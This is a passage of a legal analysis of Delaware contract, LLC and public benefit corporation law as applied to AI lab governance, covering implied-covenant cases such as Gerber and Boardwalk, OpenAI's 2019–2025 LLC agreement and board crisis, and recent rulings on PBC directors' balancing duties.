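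Strine and Laster, two judges with long experience of these disputes, challenged the theory's factual basis in "The Siren Song of Unlimited Contractual Freedom" (2015). They saw little sign that public investors bargain over the agreements or even read them. The sponsor's lawyers write a long, complex document, and investors can only accept it or decline to invest. Because every agreement is different, a ruling on one does little to predict how a court will read the next, so it is hard to see how the market could price the terms accurately. Strine and Laster favored keeping a core duty of loyalty in publicly traded entities, whatever the agreement provided.

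Neither side had in mind a company meant to benefit the general public. Easterbrook and Fischel acknowledged that their argument works only when the contracting parties bear the full costs of their agreement. Someone harmed by a dangerous AI model never bought units at a discount to make up for the managers' weak duties. The theory gives no reason to expect investors and founders to bargain for that person's safety, and Easterbrook and Fischel would look to regulation and tort law to protect it.

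Strine and Laster's remedy would not help the public much either, since the duty of loyalty they want to preserve is owed to the entity and its investors. It could even hinder a public mission. Managers who refuse to release a profitable model because it is dangerous may prefer an agreement in which investors accept in advance that the mission comes first, as OpenAI's investors did in its LLC agreement. In this situation, the contractual theory supports a public mission better than the approach its critics favor, because it lets a company put almost anything ahead of profit.

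The theory can't supply someone to enforce the mission, but the LLC Act allows an agreement to give rights to non-parties. A lab could therefore let a charity or an outside safety body sue over a broken commitment. Without such a clause, enforcement depends on the people who signed. If the commitment becomes expensive, they may all want to drop it, and they can usually amend the agreement to do so.

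### Two meanings of good faith in *Gerber*

Investors keep the implied covenant no matter what else they have given up, and the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Gerber v. Enter. Prods. Holdings, LLC* (2013) shows how much protection it gives. Joel Gerber owned units, the partnership equivalent of shares, in EPE, an oil and gas partnership controlled by the businessman Dan Duncan. In 2007 EPE bought the general partner of another pipeline business from a Duncan affiliate for units worth $1.1 billion. Two years later EPE sold that general partner to a different Duncan partnership for about $100 million. In 2010 EPE merged with the buyer and ceased to exist independently. The Court of Chancery found that a main purpose of the merger was to extinguish EPE's legal claims over the two earlier deals.

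EPE's agreement had replaced fiduciary duties with a contractual duty to act in good faith, which it defined as believing that an action was in the partnership's best interests. Two other terms protected the general partner. Approval by a committee of independent directors cleared any transaction involving a conflict of interest, and a general partner who relied on an expert's opinion was "conclusively presumed" to have acted in good faith.

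The general partner had obtained both the committee's approval of the 2009 sale and an opinion from Morgan Stanley that the price was fair. But the bank had looked at the combined price of that sale and a second one that closed the same day, and it expressly declined to judge either separately. Its opinion on the 2010 merger did not value the legal claims that the merger would eliminate.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, reasoning that a conclusive presumption of good faith also barred a claim under the implied covenant of good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because "good faith" means different things in the two contexts. In EPE's agreement, as in fiduciary law, it concerned what the general partner believed when it acted. Under the implied covenant, it means "faithfulness to the scope, purpose, and terms of the parties' contract," and a court asks what the parties would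 have agreed about the disputed conduct if they had thought to discuss it when they made the contract.

The presumption therefore protected the general partner from a claim that it had broken its contractual duty, but not from a claim that it had abused the presumption. The justices were confident that investors would have insisted on a fairness opinion that covered the price they were actually getting. They also gave more extreme examples, such as a controlling owner who bribes the banker or conceals facts that would change the banker's mind. If the clause protected even those owners, the investors' bargain would be worth very little.

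An AI lab's LLC agreement might conclusively presume good faith whenever managers release a model in reliance on an outside evaluator's safety report. The clause would probably not protect managers who hid failed tests from the evaluator, just as a similar clause would probably not protect a general partner who deceived its banker. The same should be true of managers who commissioned a report on a weaker version of the model.

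*Gerber* also limited who can be liable under the implied covenant. The covenant binds only the parties to a contract, and the general partner was the only defendant that had signed this one, so Duncan's estate and the directors who approved the deals were not bound. The court left the trial judge to decide whether they might be liable for helping the general partner break the contract or inducing it to do so.

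### *Dieckman* and sole discretion

In *Dieckman v. Regency GP LP* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court used the covenant to protect the approval process. Regency, another energy partnership, was merging with an affiliate. Its agreement eliminated fiduciary duties but gave the general partner safe harbors, including approval by an independent conflicts committee and approval by the unaffiliated investors. The general partner obtained both approvals. But according to the complaint, one committee member had left the board of an affiliated company just before joining the committee and returned to that board when the merger closed. The document asking investors to vote for the merger described the committee as independent.

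The agreement did not expressly forbid the general partner to mislead investors in that document, but the justices thought the prohibition too obvious to need writing down. The general partner could not use deception or a conflicted committee to gain the protection of a safe harbor. The justices also noted that public investors don't negotiate these agreements, and said that courts should read ambiguous terms in line with investors' reasonable expectations. That is a concession to critics of the contractual theory, although courts would still be interpreting the contract. The ruling only let the suit proceed, and the defendants won after a trial in 2021 because the Court of Chancery found the merger fair.

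The covenant is much weaker when an agreement already covers the subject. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), the consulting firm Booz Allen bought back retired executives' shares shortly before a lucrative sale, so the gains went to those still working there. The contract gave the firm the right to redeem the shares, and a divided Delaware Supreme Court would not add a term requiring the firm to wait.

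Many agreements give managers "sole discretion" over a decision, and *Miller v. HCP & Co.* (2018) shows that this lets them do almost anything. An LLC agreement waived fiduciary duties and let the board choose in its sole discretion how to sell the company, as long as the buyer was an independent third party. The controlling investors would be paid first from the proceeds, so they had little reason to hold out for a higher price. A minority member argued that the implied covenant required an open sale process. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because the parties had considered how a sale should happen and left it to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed, but added that a board with sole discretion must still use it consistently with the covenant.

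A manager with sole discretion over model releases would therefore have a strong defense to a claim that the implied covenant required more testing. The claim would be stronger if the agreement also required an independent safety review and the manager had rigged that review. An investor who cares about testing should ask for a testing requirement at the outset rather than expect a judge to infer one later.

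A power to amend can be as dangerous as sole discretion. DealLawyers.com's *Del. Supreme Affirms Two Chancery Court M&A Decisions* (2025) describes a suit against the private equity firm Warburg Pincus by minority members of an LLC. The minority members had a right to join any sale on the same terms as the majority investors, but the majority negotiated a different deal for itself, and an amendment removed that right. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim that this violated the implied covenant, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in December 2025. A safety clause in an LLC agreement would need protection against amendment as well as breach.

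### Boardwalk: a breach without damages

The clause at the center of the Boardwalk litigation worked much as a safety condition on a model release might. Loews Corporation formed Boardwalk Pipeline Partners in 2005, when federal regulators adopted a tax policy that favored pipelines owned by partnerships. In case the policy changed, Loews kept a call right that let the general partner buy out the public investors. Before using it, the general partner needed an acceptable opinion from counsel that Boardwalk's tax status was reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect on the maximum rates the partnership could charge.

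In March 2018 the regulators proposed ending the tax allowance. Boardwalk's preliminary assessment was that this would hardly affect its rates, but the law firm Baker Botts still prepared the opinion Loews wanted. Baker Botts assumed that the proposal would take effect unchanged, and it treated a reduction in one cost as a reduction in rates, although regulators set rates by looking at all the costs together. Notes by one of the firm's partners read "no effect–screw min," which the Delaware Supreme Court later thought could reasonably mean "screw minority." A second firm, Skadden, advised that accepting the opinion would be reasonable but did not examine whether rates would fall.

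The general partner bought the units in July 2018 for about $1.5 billion, or $12.06 each. Almost immediately after the deal closed, the regulators issued final decisions that did not affect Boardwalk's maximum rates.

After a trial, the Court of Chancery ruled in November 2021 that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith, and awarded the investors nearly $690 million. In December 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award in *Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP v. Bandera Master Fund LP*, in an opinion by Chief Justice Seitz. Under the partnership agreement, the general partner was liable for damages only if it had acted in bad faith, and its good faith was conclusively presumed if it relied on counsel, as it had on Skadden. The Court of Chancery took this to mean that there had been no breach of contract at all, and in 2024 it dismissed the rest of the case.

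Justice Traynor (2025), writing for a majority of three in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* on December 10, 2025, said that this misread the 2022 decision. That decision had excused the general partner from damages without deciding whether it broke the contract, and the majority now held that it had. The Baker Botts opinion was a separate condition of the buyout and had to reflect the lawyers' honest professional judgment. The investors' protection would be "toothless" if a second firm could cure a bad-faith opinion by calling it acceptable.

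The general partner still does not have to pay. The investors sought money under equitable theories instead of ordinary damages, but the majority held that the exculpation clause covered those claims too. The investors can still pursue claims against the parent company, Loews, for wrongfully interfering with the partnership agreement. *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026), which the Delaware Supreme Court decided on January 20, also revived their claim that exercising the call right had unjustly enriched Loews. The case then returned to the Court of Chancery. Loews's chief executive, Ben Tisch (2026), called the case "potentially highly consequential" in February in *Loews Corporation Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Remarks*.

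Justices LeGrow and Valihura dissented. They thought the trial judge should have asked only whether Baker Botts sincerely held its view. In their opinion, the judge had instead substituted a different interpretation of the contract and treated the firm's disagreement as bad faith. They also thought the implied covenant did not apply, because the agreement spelled out the conditions for a buyout. The majority had the stronger position on the facts, because the trial judge had repeatedly found the lead lawyer's testimony not credible. But the split shows how hard it is to predict outcomes when a contract depends on an expert's good faith.

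The case supports Strine and Laster in another way. In April 2018 Loews disclosed that it was considering the buyout, and the unit price rose at first. It then fell steadily as investors worked out that the agreement set the buyout price by averaging the previous 180 days of trading, so each low price lowered the average further. The formula had been in a public document since 2005. If traders had priced it in from the start, as the contractual theory assumes, the unit price should not have taken so long to adjust to the disclosure.

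Boardwalk is encouraging for AI labs because it shows that courts will take an expert condition seriously. If an LLC agreement allowed a release only after an outside evaluator had found the model safe, an insincere report from the evaluator would probably not satisfy that condition. But *The Latest Bandera Decision* (2026), a note for lawyers who write formal opinions, warns against making a deal depend on an opinion from a party's own counsel, because the client may press for the answer it wants. Evaluators whom labs choose and pay could face the same pressure.

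An exculpation clause can prevent the injured party from recovering damages from the party that breached the agreement. Because Boardwalk's clause covered only monetary liability, an injunction might have stopped the buyout before it closed. An investor who wanted to stop a lab with a similar agreement from releasing a model would likewise have to go to court before the release.

### What corporations cannot remove

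Corporate certificates usually contain little detail, and Morris James notes that they leave much of the relationship between managers and owners to the judge-made law of fiduciary duty. The General Corporation Law has no provision like section 18-1101. The table compares what each kind of company can do in its governing documents.

| | LLC agreement or partnership agreement | Certificate of incorporation |
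|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Can eliminate it | Can remove damages but not the duty |
| Duty of loyalty | Can eliminate it | Cannot eliminate it, but can give up specified business opportunities |
| Damages for acting in bad faith | Can remove them, except for bad-faith violations of the implied covenant | Cannot remove them |

A lab that converts from an LLC to a corporation therefore gives up some contractual freedom. A corporation can still make some contracts with individual stockholders, including agreements that restrict the board, which were the subject of the *Moelis* litigation. Stockholders can also make promises about their own right to sue.

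The Court of Chancery considered the limits of those promises in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P. v. Rich* (2023). Fugue, a cloud security company, needed money, and a group led by the investor George Rich agreed to provide it. As part of the deal, existing investors, including the venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates, signed a voting agreement with a "drag-along" clause. If the board and certain stockholders approved a sale that met listed conditions, the others had to go along. They also promised not to sue over such a sale, even for breach of fiduciary duty.

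Fugue later sold for $120 million. The venture funds sued, alleging, among other things, that insiders had learned of the buyer's interest and then issued themselves cheap stock and options. The defendants relied on the promise not to sue.

Vice Chancellor Laster, who had doubted that public investors bargain over such terms, declined to hold the promise invalid on its face. Laster reasoned that fiduciary law has always let beneficiaries approve specific conduct in advance, and applied a two-part test. The promise must be narrow, covering a particular kind of transaction instead of excusing directors generally. It must also be reasonable, which depends on factors such as how clearly the parties wrote it and whether the stockholders understood it, could have refused it and got something in return. The promise passed both parts because the stockholders were professional investors who had signed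 a negotiated contract about a specific kind of sale.

Laster still let the suit go forward. He held that public policy does not allow a contract to shield people from liability for harm they cause intentionally, so the promise could not bar a claim that the directors had acted in bad faith. The complaint alleged enough to support that claim.

The ruling is consistent with Strine and Laster's article because it gives weight to a promise when there is good evidence that the people who made it understood it. By the same reasoning, a promise buried in the terms of shares that millions of people buy on an exchange would be much harder to enforce.

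A lab organized as a corporation could use such a promise to protect its mission. Its major investors might agree not to sue if the board delays a model that has failed a specified safety test, which would remove one source of pressure to release it. But the lab could also ask them not to sue if the board releases a model despite a failed test, and a court might well enforce that promise if it were equally specific. The promise would not protect directors who released the model knowing that the law forbade it, because that is bad faith.

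## OpenAI's LLC agreement, 2019 to 2025

From 2019 to October 2025, OpenAI put a charitable mission ahead of its investors' profits by using the freedom Delaware law gave it to replace fiduciary duties with contract terms. A nonprofit corporation controlled the business throughout, and its directors owed duties under charity law that the contract did not create.

### The nonprofit's certificate

OpenAI, Inc. filed its certificate of incorporation on December 8, 2015. A copy accompanies the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that the nonprofit submitted to California's attorney general. The nonprofit's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of technology related to AI. The certificate states that this technology "will benefit the public" and that the nonprofit would seek to make it open source "when applicable." It doesn't mention safety or artificial general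 intelligence (AGI). It rules out private gain and irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to its purposes. So if the nonprofit dissolved, anything left after its debts would go to another charity or to a government.

An April 2020 amendment introduced the better-known wording of the purpose, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Under the 2016 bylaws, the directors were the nonprofit's only members. They elected and removed one another and needed no outside vote to amend the certificate. The bylaws also let the board dismiss any officer, with or without cause.

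### Capped profits and the warning to investors

Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, but its directors came to believe it needed billions for computing power and staff. In March 2019 they created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that could take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a maximum return, and the nonprofit would own everything above it. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

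Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the company had been "very nervous" about the incentive for unlimited profit. A cap this high did little to weaken that incentive in the short run. An investor whose stake had grown tenfold still wanted it to grow further, as an investor in any other company would. The cap mainly affected who would receive the proceeds if OpenAI became extremely valuable.

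In 2019, OpenAI moved its business into an LLC called OpenAI Global to take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Microsoft eventually held 49 percent and committed up to $13 billion. The nonprofit, employees and other investors held the rest through a holding company. The nonprofit also wholly owned OpenAI GP, the company that managed OpenAI Global. The nonprofit's board could therefore make business decisions itself, whereas a controlling stockholder in a corporation has to work through the directors it elects.

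Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted part of OpenAI Global's operating agreement in a May letter. The agreement provided that the company's duty to the mission and the principles of the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." Investors also received a warning that they might lose everything, with advice to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation," because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world." The company might never make a profit, and it could put all its cash back into research.

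The agreement referred to the OpenAI Charter, which gave legal weight to a document that OpenAI could otherwise have ignored. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. Stockholders in an ordinary company would probably sue a board that gave up its main business to help a rival, but OpenAI's investors had accepted in writing that OpenAI might do this.

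### Who owed what to whom

Asked in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, co-founder Greg Brockman said it needed to write its own rules, including a fiduciary duty to the OpenAI Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. An LLC or partnership agreement could include these rules because Delaware lets such agreements change or remove managers' duties to investors.

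OpenAI kept most of the agreement private, as an LLC may, so it is harder to know how far it limited the managers' duties. Fried and Reiter conclude that nothing in fiduciary law restrained the nonprofit's directors from harming investors, but the published clause is narrower. It puts the mission above profit without clearly releasing the managers from all duties to investors when the mission is not at stake, and Delaware courts expect plain language before they treat a duty as eliminated. If the managers had sold themselves company property at half its value, investors would probably have had a claim unless an unpublished clause barred it.

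The directors' own duties came from the nonprofit. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that the directors owed these duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. The table shows these duties separately from the contract.

| | Duties of the nonprofit's directors | Mission clause in the LLC agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Charity law and the nonprofit's certificate | A contract with investors |
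| What it required | Advancing the charitable purpose and protecting the nonprofit's assets | Putting the mission and the OpenAI Charter ahead of profit |
| Main enforcers | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The parties to the contract |

Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025). The attorneys general supervised the nonprofit rather than the LLC, and could influence the business only because the nonprofit's board ran it.

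The parties to the contract were unlikely to enforce it. Investors rarely sue over decisions that make them money. Employees with a stake might have cared more about the mission, but their own agreement made it expensive to sue. Many held units through a holding company, Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) allowed the company to require people who stopped working for OpenAI to withdraw as members. They then had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company, or they would lose all their units. Someone who resigned over a broken safety promise might have had to choose between suing and keeping valuable equity.

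### The release vote under the old agreement

Suppose the directors in the earlier hypothetical, who released a model despite a failed safety test, sat on the nonprofit's board in 2023. Their motive of getting ahead of a competitor would have been proper only if it served the mission. If the minutes showed that they had considered only revenue, an attorney general could argue that they had intentionally acted for a purpose other than the nonprofit's, which is bad faith under *Disney*. The vote would also have violated the LLC agreement's order of priorities.

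Few boards would leave such minutes. The directors would more likely say that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful companies, citing the OpenAI Charter's statement that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. An attorney general could cite the same document's concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions." Given the deference charity boards receive under *Oberly v. Kirby*, the directors would probably win unless there was evidence that the safety argument was a pretext. The promise to assist a rival would not change this, because it applied only if the rival was close to AGI and shared OpenAI's values, and OpenAI's own board would have decided whether it did.

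The agreement protected a cautious board much more than it restrained a reckless one. If the directors instead voted to hold the model back and investors lost billions, the investors would have a very weak case. They had agreed that the mission came first, and the implied covenant rarely helps when a contract already covers the subject. They would need to show that the directors had something like a secret interest in the competitor.

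### November 2023

In May 2023, six months before the board fired him, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's directors had to use their powers to further the mission, and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors."

The board then had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outside directors. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and removed Brockman from the board. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board," and that this had hindered its ability to do its job.

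Fried and Reiter collect press reports on the reasons for this. Some directors thought that Altman was commercializing products too quickly and telling them too little. They learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

OpenAI's managers and investors pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On November 19 the board named Emmett Shear the new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless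 the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly expressed regret. On November 22 the board agreed to bring Altman back, and every director except D'Angelo left the board.

The board seems to have had the legal power to do what it did. The bylaws allowed it to dismiss an officer without cause, and four votes out of six were enough to remove a director. The investors had no vote. Altman returned through a negotiated settlement, and no court held that the board had acted wrongly.

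The director's answer to Kwon was also easier to defend legally than it sounds. The LLC agreement put the mission ahead of the company's profits, and a charity formed to make AGI safe might in some circumstances have to shut down its own business. But *Oberly* also requires a charity's directors to protect its assets, and the nonprofit's main asset was its stake in that business. The directors would have needed a good reason to believe that destroying the business served the mission. Their public statement gave a reason to distrust Altman but did not explain why destroying the business would serve the mission.

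The agreement could make investors accept losses, but it could not make employees stay or stop Microsoft from hiring them, so a board that held firm might soon have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Money may also have shaped the employees' choice. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the protest letter would have carried more weight if the signers had not had an interest in a company worth $80 billion to $90 billion. OpenAI later called a similar charge outrageous and said there was "zero support" for it. Employees could have signed out of loyalty to Altman, financial interest or both, and the letter doesn't show how much each mattered.

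Observers disagree about whether the board did its job. Aprill and colleagues argue that if the directors could no longer supervise their chief executive, they acted responsibly by finding out whether the company was still serving its legal purposes. Fried and Reiter think the board endangered investors and defeated its own aims. Altman stayed, and most of the directors left. Some people known for caring about safety, including Sutskever and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, later started rival companies.

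Fried and Reiter are right that the board lost the fight and ended up with less influence than before. Their evidence that the fight made OpenAI less safe is weaker. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so it is hard to treat their later departures simply as harm caused by the attempt to remove him. Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson in their 2024 essay, "AI firms mustn't govern themselves." The episode also never tested the mission clause on a particular safety decision, such as whether to release a model, which the board might have found easier to explain to the staff.

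### The fight over restructuring

In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it adopted a more conventional for-profit structure, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. That December, OpenAI proposed converting the LLC into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares but lose control, and would pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness," as quoted in ProMarket.

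In April 2025 a group that included legal scholars, Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. Their open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), identified six safeguards that the plan put at risk. Under the existing structure, profit came second to the mission, the attorneys general could enforce the directors' duty to advance that mission, and investors' returns were capped. OpenAI had also committed to a majority-independent board, to the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI, and to assisting a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI.

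The signatories did not think a fair price could make up for losing control. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They also disputed OpenAI's complaint that its structure kept the board from directly considering investors' interests. They argued that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so helped the mission, and was barred only from favoring investors at the mission's expense.

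On May 5, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but argued in its May letter that choosing a company's directors gives less control than running the company. If the PBC's directors struck the balance in favor of profit, the nonprofit might fire them, but their replacements would owe the same duties and might feel bound to make the same choice. And since the attorneys general could act only through the nonprofit, they would also lose any power it lost.

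The point about replacements is somewhat overstated. Directors who must balance several interests have a lot of discretion, so the nonprofit could look for people who would usually favor safety. But the LLC agreement required the managers to put the mission first, while an ordinary PBC certificate would only have allowed directors to do so.

In a May 15 letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI answered a separate petition from nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders, who had accused it of failing to protect charitable assets. OpenAI replied that those assets were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the business. It said the nonprofit had received an equity stake in 2019 in exchange for property transferred at a price based on an independent valuation, and that nobody had diverted the nonprofit's holdings to private use. A related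 argument about Elon Musk's donations was already before a court in Musk's lawsuit.

The letter also explained that OpenAI wanted to change because many potential investors had turned it down over its structure, while Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and could veto a sale or a change to the mission. It pointed to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as another nonprofit that controls a business. But Fried and Reiter note that Mozilla's foundation owns the whole company, which has no outside investors.

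The promised powers addressed some of Not For Private Gain's questions about control, but not its objection about duties. OpenAI confirmed in its letter that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against other interests. In June, two of the group's signatories, Dorff and Whitmer (2025), wrote in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that the mission would keep its absolute priority only if OpenAI put that priority in the PBC's certificate. Otherwise, they warned, the attorneys general might find themselves "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment."

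OpenAI needed money, but that was a better reason to drop the profit cap than to weaken the mission's priority. A company can issue ordinary shares and still tell buyers that safety comes first. When the LLC became OpenAI Group PBC in October 2025, investors got uncapped shares, while the attorneys general obtained continued nonprofit control and a clause putting the mission first on safety and security issues. The attorneys general had a bargaining position because investors wanted the nonprofit's consent and the officials could challenge it. The board had lacked such a position in 2023, when its legal powers were of little use against employees who could leave.

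## Delaware's public benefit corporation statute

OpenAI wrote the rules in its LLC agreement, but its business is now a public benefit corporation (PBC) and must follow rules that the Delaware General Assembly wrote for all PBCs, including Anthropic. The General Assembly enacted these rules, sections 361 to 368 of the General Corporation Law, in 2013. The history notes in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* list no amendment after 2020.

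Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be, in industries from banking to AI. Few court rulings address the duties of PBC directors. The most detailed, from July 2026, was in the directors' favor.

### Naming a benefit

A public benefit corporation is an ordinary corporation except where the statute provides otherwise, so its directors owe the usual duties of care and loyalty and face the same oversight claims. Section 362 requires the certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any positive effect on people other than the stockholders, or a reduction in a negative effect. A lab could name the responsible development of AI, or something much narrower, such as preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons.

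Defining the public benefit narrowly in the certificate would give a judge a more specific standard to apply, but it would not prohibit anything, because directors would still weigh the benefit against other interests. A lab that wants to bar itself from certain releases needs a separate clause.

Section 366 requires the board to report to stockholders at least every two years. The report must include the objectives the board has chosen for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board can keep the report from the public unless the certificate or bylaws require otherwise. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) noted that many other states are stricter and require outside evaluations and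 a public report every year.

If a lab listed a release test among its objectives, it would have to give stockholders facts about how its models had performed on the test. A poor result would embarrass the lab, and a false report would expose its directors to a claim for breach of the duty of loyalty.

Section 363 bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC, so the OpenAI Foundation cannot merge into OpenAI Group.

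### Balancing without weights

Section 365(a) requires a PBC's board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the public benefit, but it sets no weights or order of priority. A board can therefore comply whether it usually favors profit or safety.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may help other people only as a means of making the company more valuable to its stockholders. This rule rarely stops them from being careful, because they can nearly always argue that a safer product is worth more in the long run. But it matters when caution will cost stockholders money they can never recover, as in a sale of the company. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available. If a reckless buyer offered $100 billion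 for an AI lab and a careful one offered $90 billion, the board would have to prefer the reckless buyer. A PBC's board may weigh the difference in price against the danger.

Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people affected by the corporation's conduct, so those people have no claim if the board ignores them. If a terrorist used a lab's model to make a poison, for example, the victims would be materially affected by the lab's conduct but couldn't sue the directors for failing to weigh their interests.

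Section 365(b) also contains a safe harbor for decisions that require balancing. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe this as a business judgment rule written into the statute.

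The safe harbor goes further than exculpation, which blocks only damages. Directors within the safe harbor have committed no breach, so a court would seem to have nothing to enjoin. A stockholder trying to stop a dangerous release would then lose an important remedy.

### MPower's rescue

The July 2026 ruling concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. The terms of its own loans required MPower to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it was about to fall short. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its stock. They offered new money on condition that they could convert the old debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Conversion would give the two firms nearly 85 percent of the company.

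MPower's board appointed a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, who looked for a less dilutive offer. Holders of more than half the stock objected and demanded a vote, which MPower's chief executive and the company's lawyer had also recommended. The committee approved the deal in March without a vote, and stockholders who owned nearly 30 percent of the company sued.

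Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). Cook held that directors selling a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no duty under *Revlon* to put price first, because section 365(a) requires them to consider other interests too. Cook left open whether courts should examine such sales more closely than other PBC decisions by asking whether the directors struck a reasonable balance.

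That question did not affect the outcome because the safe harbor protected the committee. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee's members were disinterested but argued that it should have searched harder for a better deal. This argument concerned only the stockholders' financial interests, and Cook reasoned that plaintiffs must address all three interests in section 365(a) to show that PBC directors were uninformed. The decision was not irrational either. Courts treat that condition much like the test for corporate waste, which requires that a company got essentially nothing for what it gave, and MPower got cash it badly needed.

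The plaintiffs also argued that the committee had never balanced the competing interests at all. They made this argument only in a brief and without supporting facts, although they could have used section 220 of the General Corporation Law to request the company's records before suing. The decision therefore gives little guidance on what counts as proper balancing. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) cautions against reading too much into a dismissal that depended heavily on the plaintiffs' concessions, and notes that a higher court may take a different view.

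An AI lab's stockholders could learn from these mistakes by requesting the minutes and briefing papers for a release, then alleging specifically that nobody had told the board about the danger to the public. But the directors' lawyers have read the same opinion. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. Gibson Dunn gives similar advice but adds that the quality of the discussion will matter more than formal references to each interest. That is probably right where plaintiffs have obtained the records, but careful minutes will still be hard to attack.

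The ruling also helps investors who press a board for a decision. The MPower plaintiffs sued the two lenders for aiding an alleged breach by the directors, and that claim failed because there was no breach to aid. If a major investor urged a lab to release a model early and the directors stayed within the safe harbor, the investor would have the same defense. The defense would not protect an investor who had broken a duty of its own.

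### A kind of bad faith that depends on the certificate

Under *Disney* and *Stone*, a PBC's directors would ordinarily breach their duty of loyalty if they knew that they had to balance the three interests and refused to do so. They would then be personally liable for any damages.

Section 365(c) provides that if directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to meet the statute's balancing requirement is not bad faith or disloyalty under sections 102(b)(7) and 145, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides." Section 102(b)(7) allows exculpation, and section 145 lets a corporation cover directors' legal costs, and sometimes the judgments against them, if they acted in good faith.

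Section 365(c) mixes fiduciary law and contract in an unusual way. A corporation's certificate normally cannot change what counts as bad faith, but this section excludes one kind of knowing neglect from bad faith and lets each company reverse that exclusion in its certificate.

Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains that directors originally had this protection only if the certificate gave it to them. Since July 2020 they have had it unless the certificate removes it, so founders who don't consider the question get the rule that favors directors.

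Section 365(c) protects directors from paying damages only through an exculpation clause, so directors of a PBC without one would be exposed. It also does not protect directors who mislead stockholders or knowingly break some other law. Because the section applies only for the purposes of exculpation and indemnification, a court asked for an injunction could still treat a refusal to balance as a breach.

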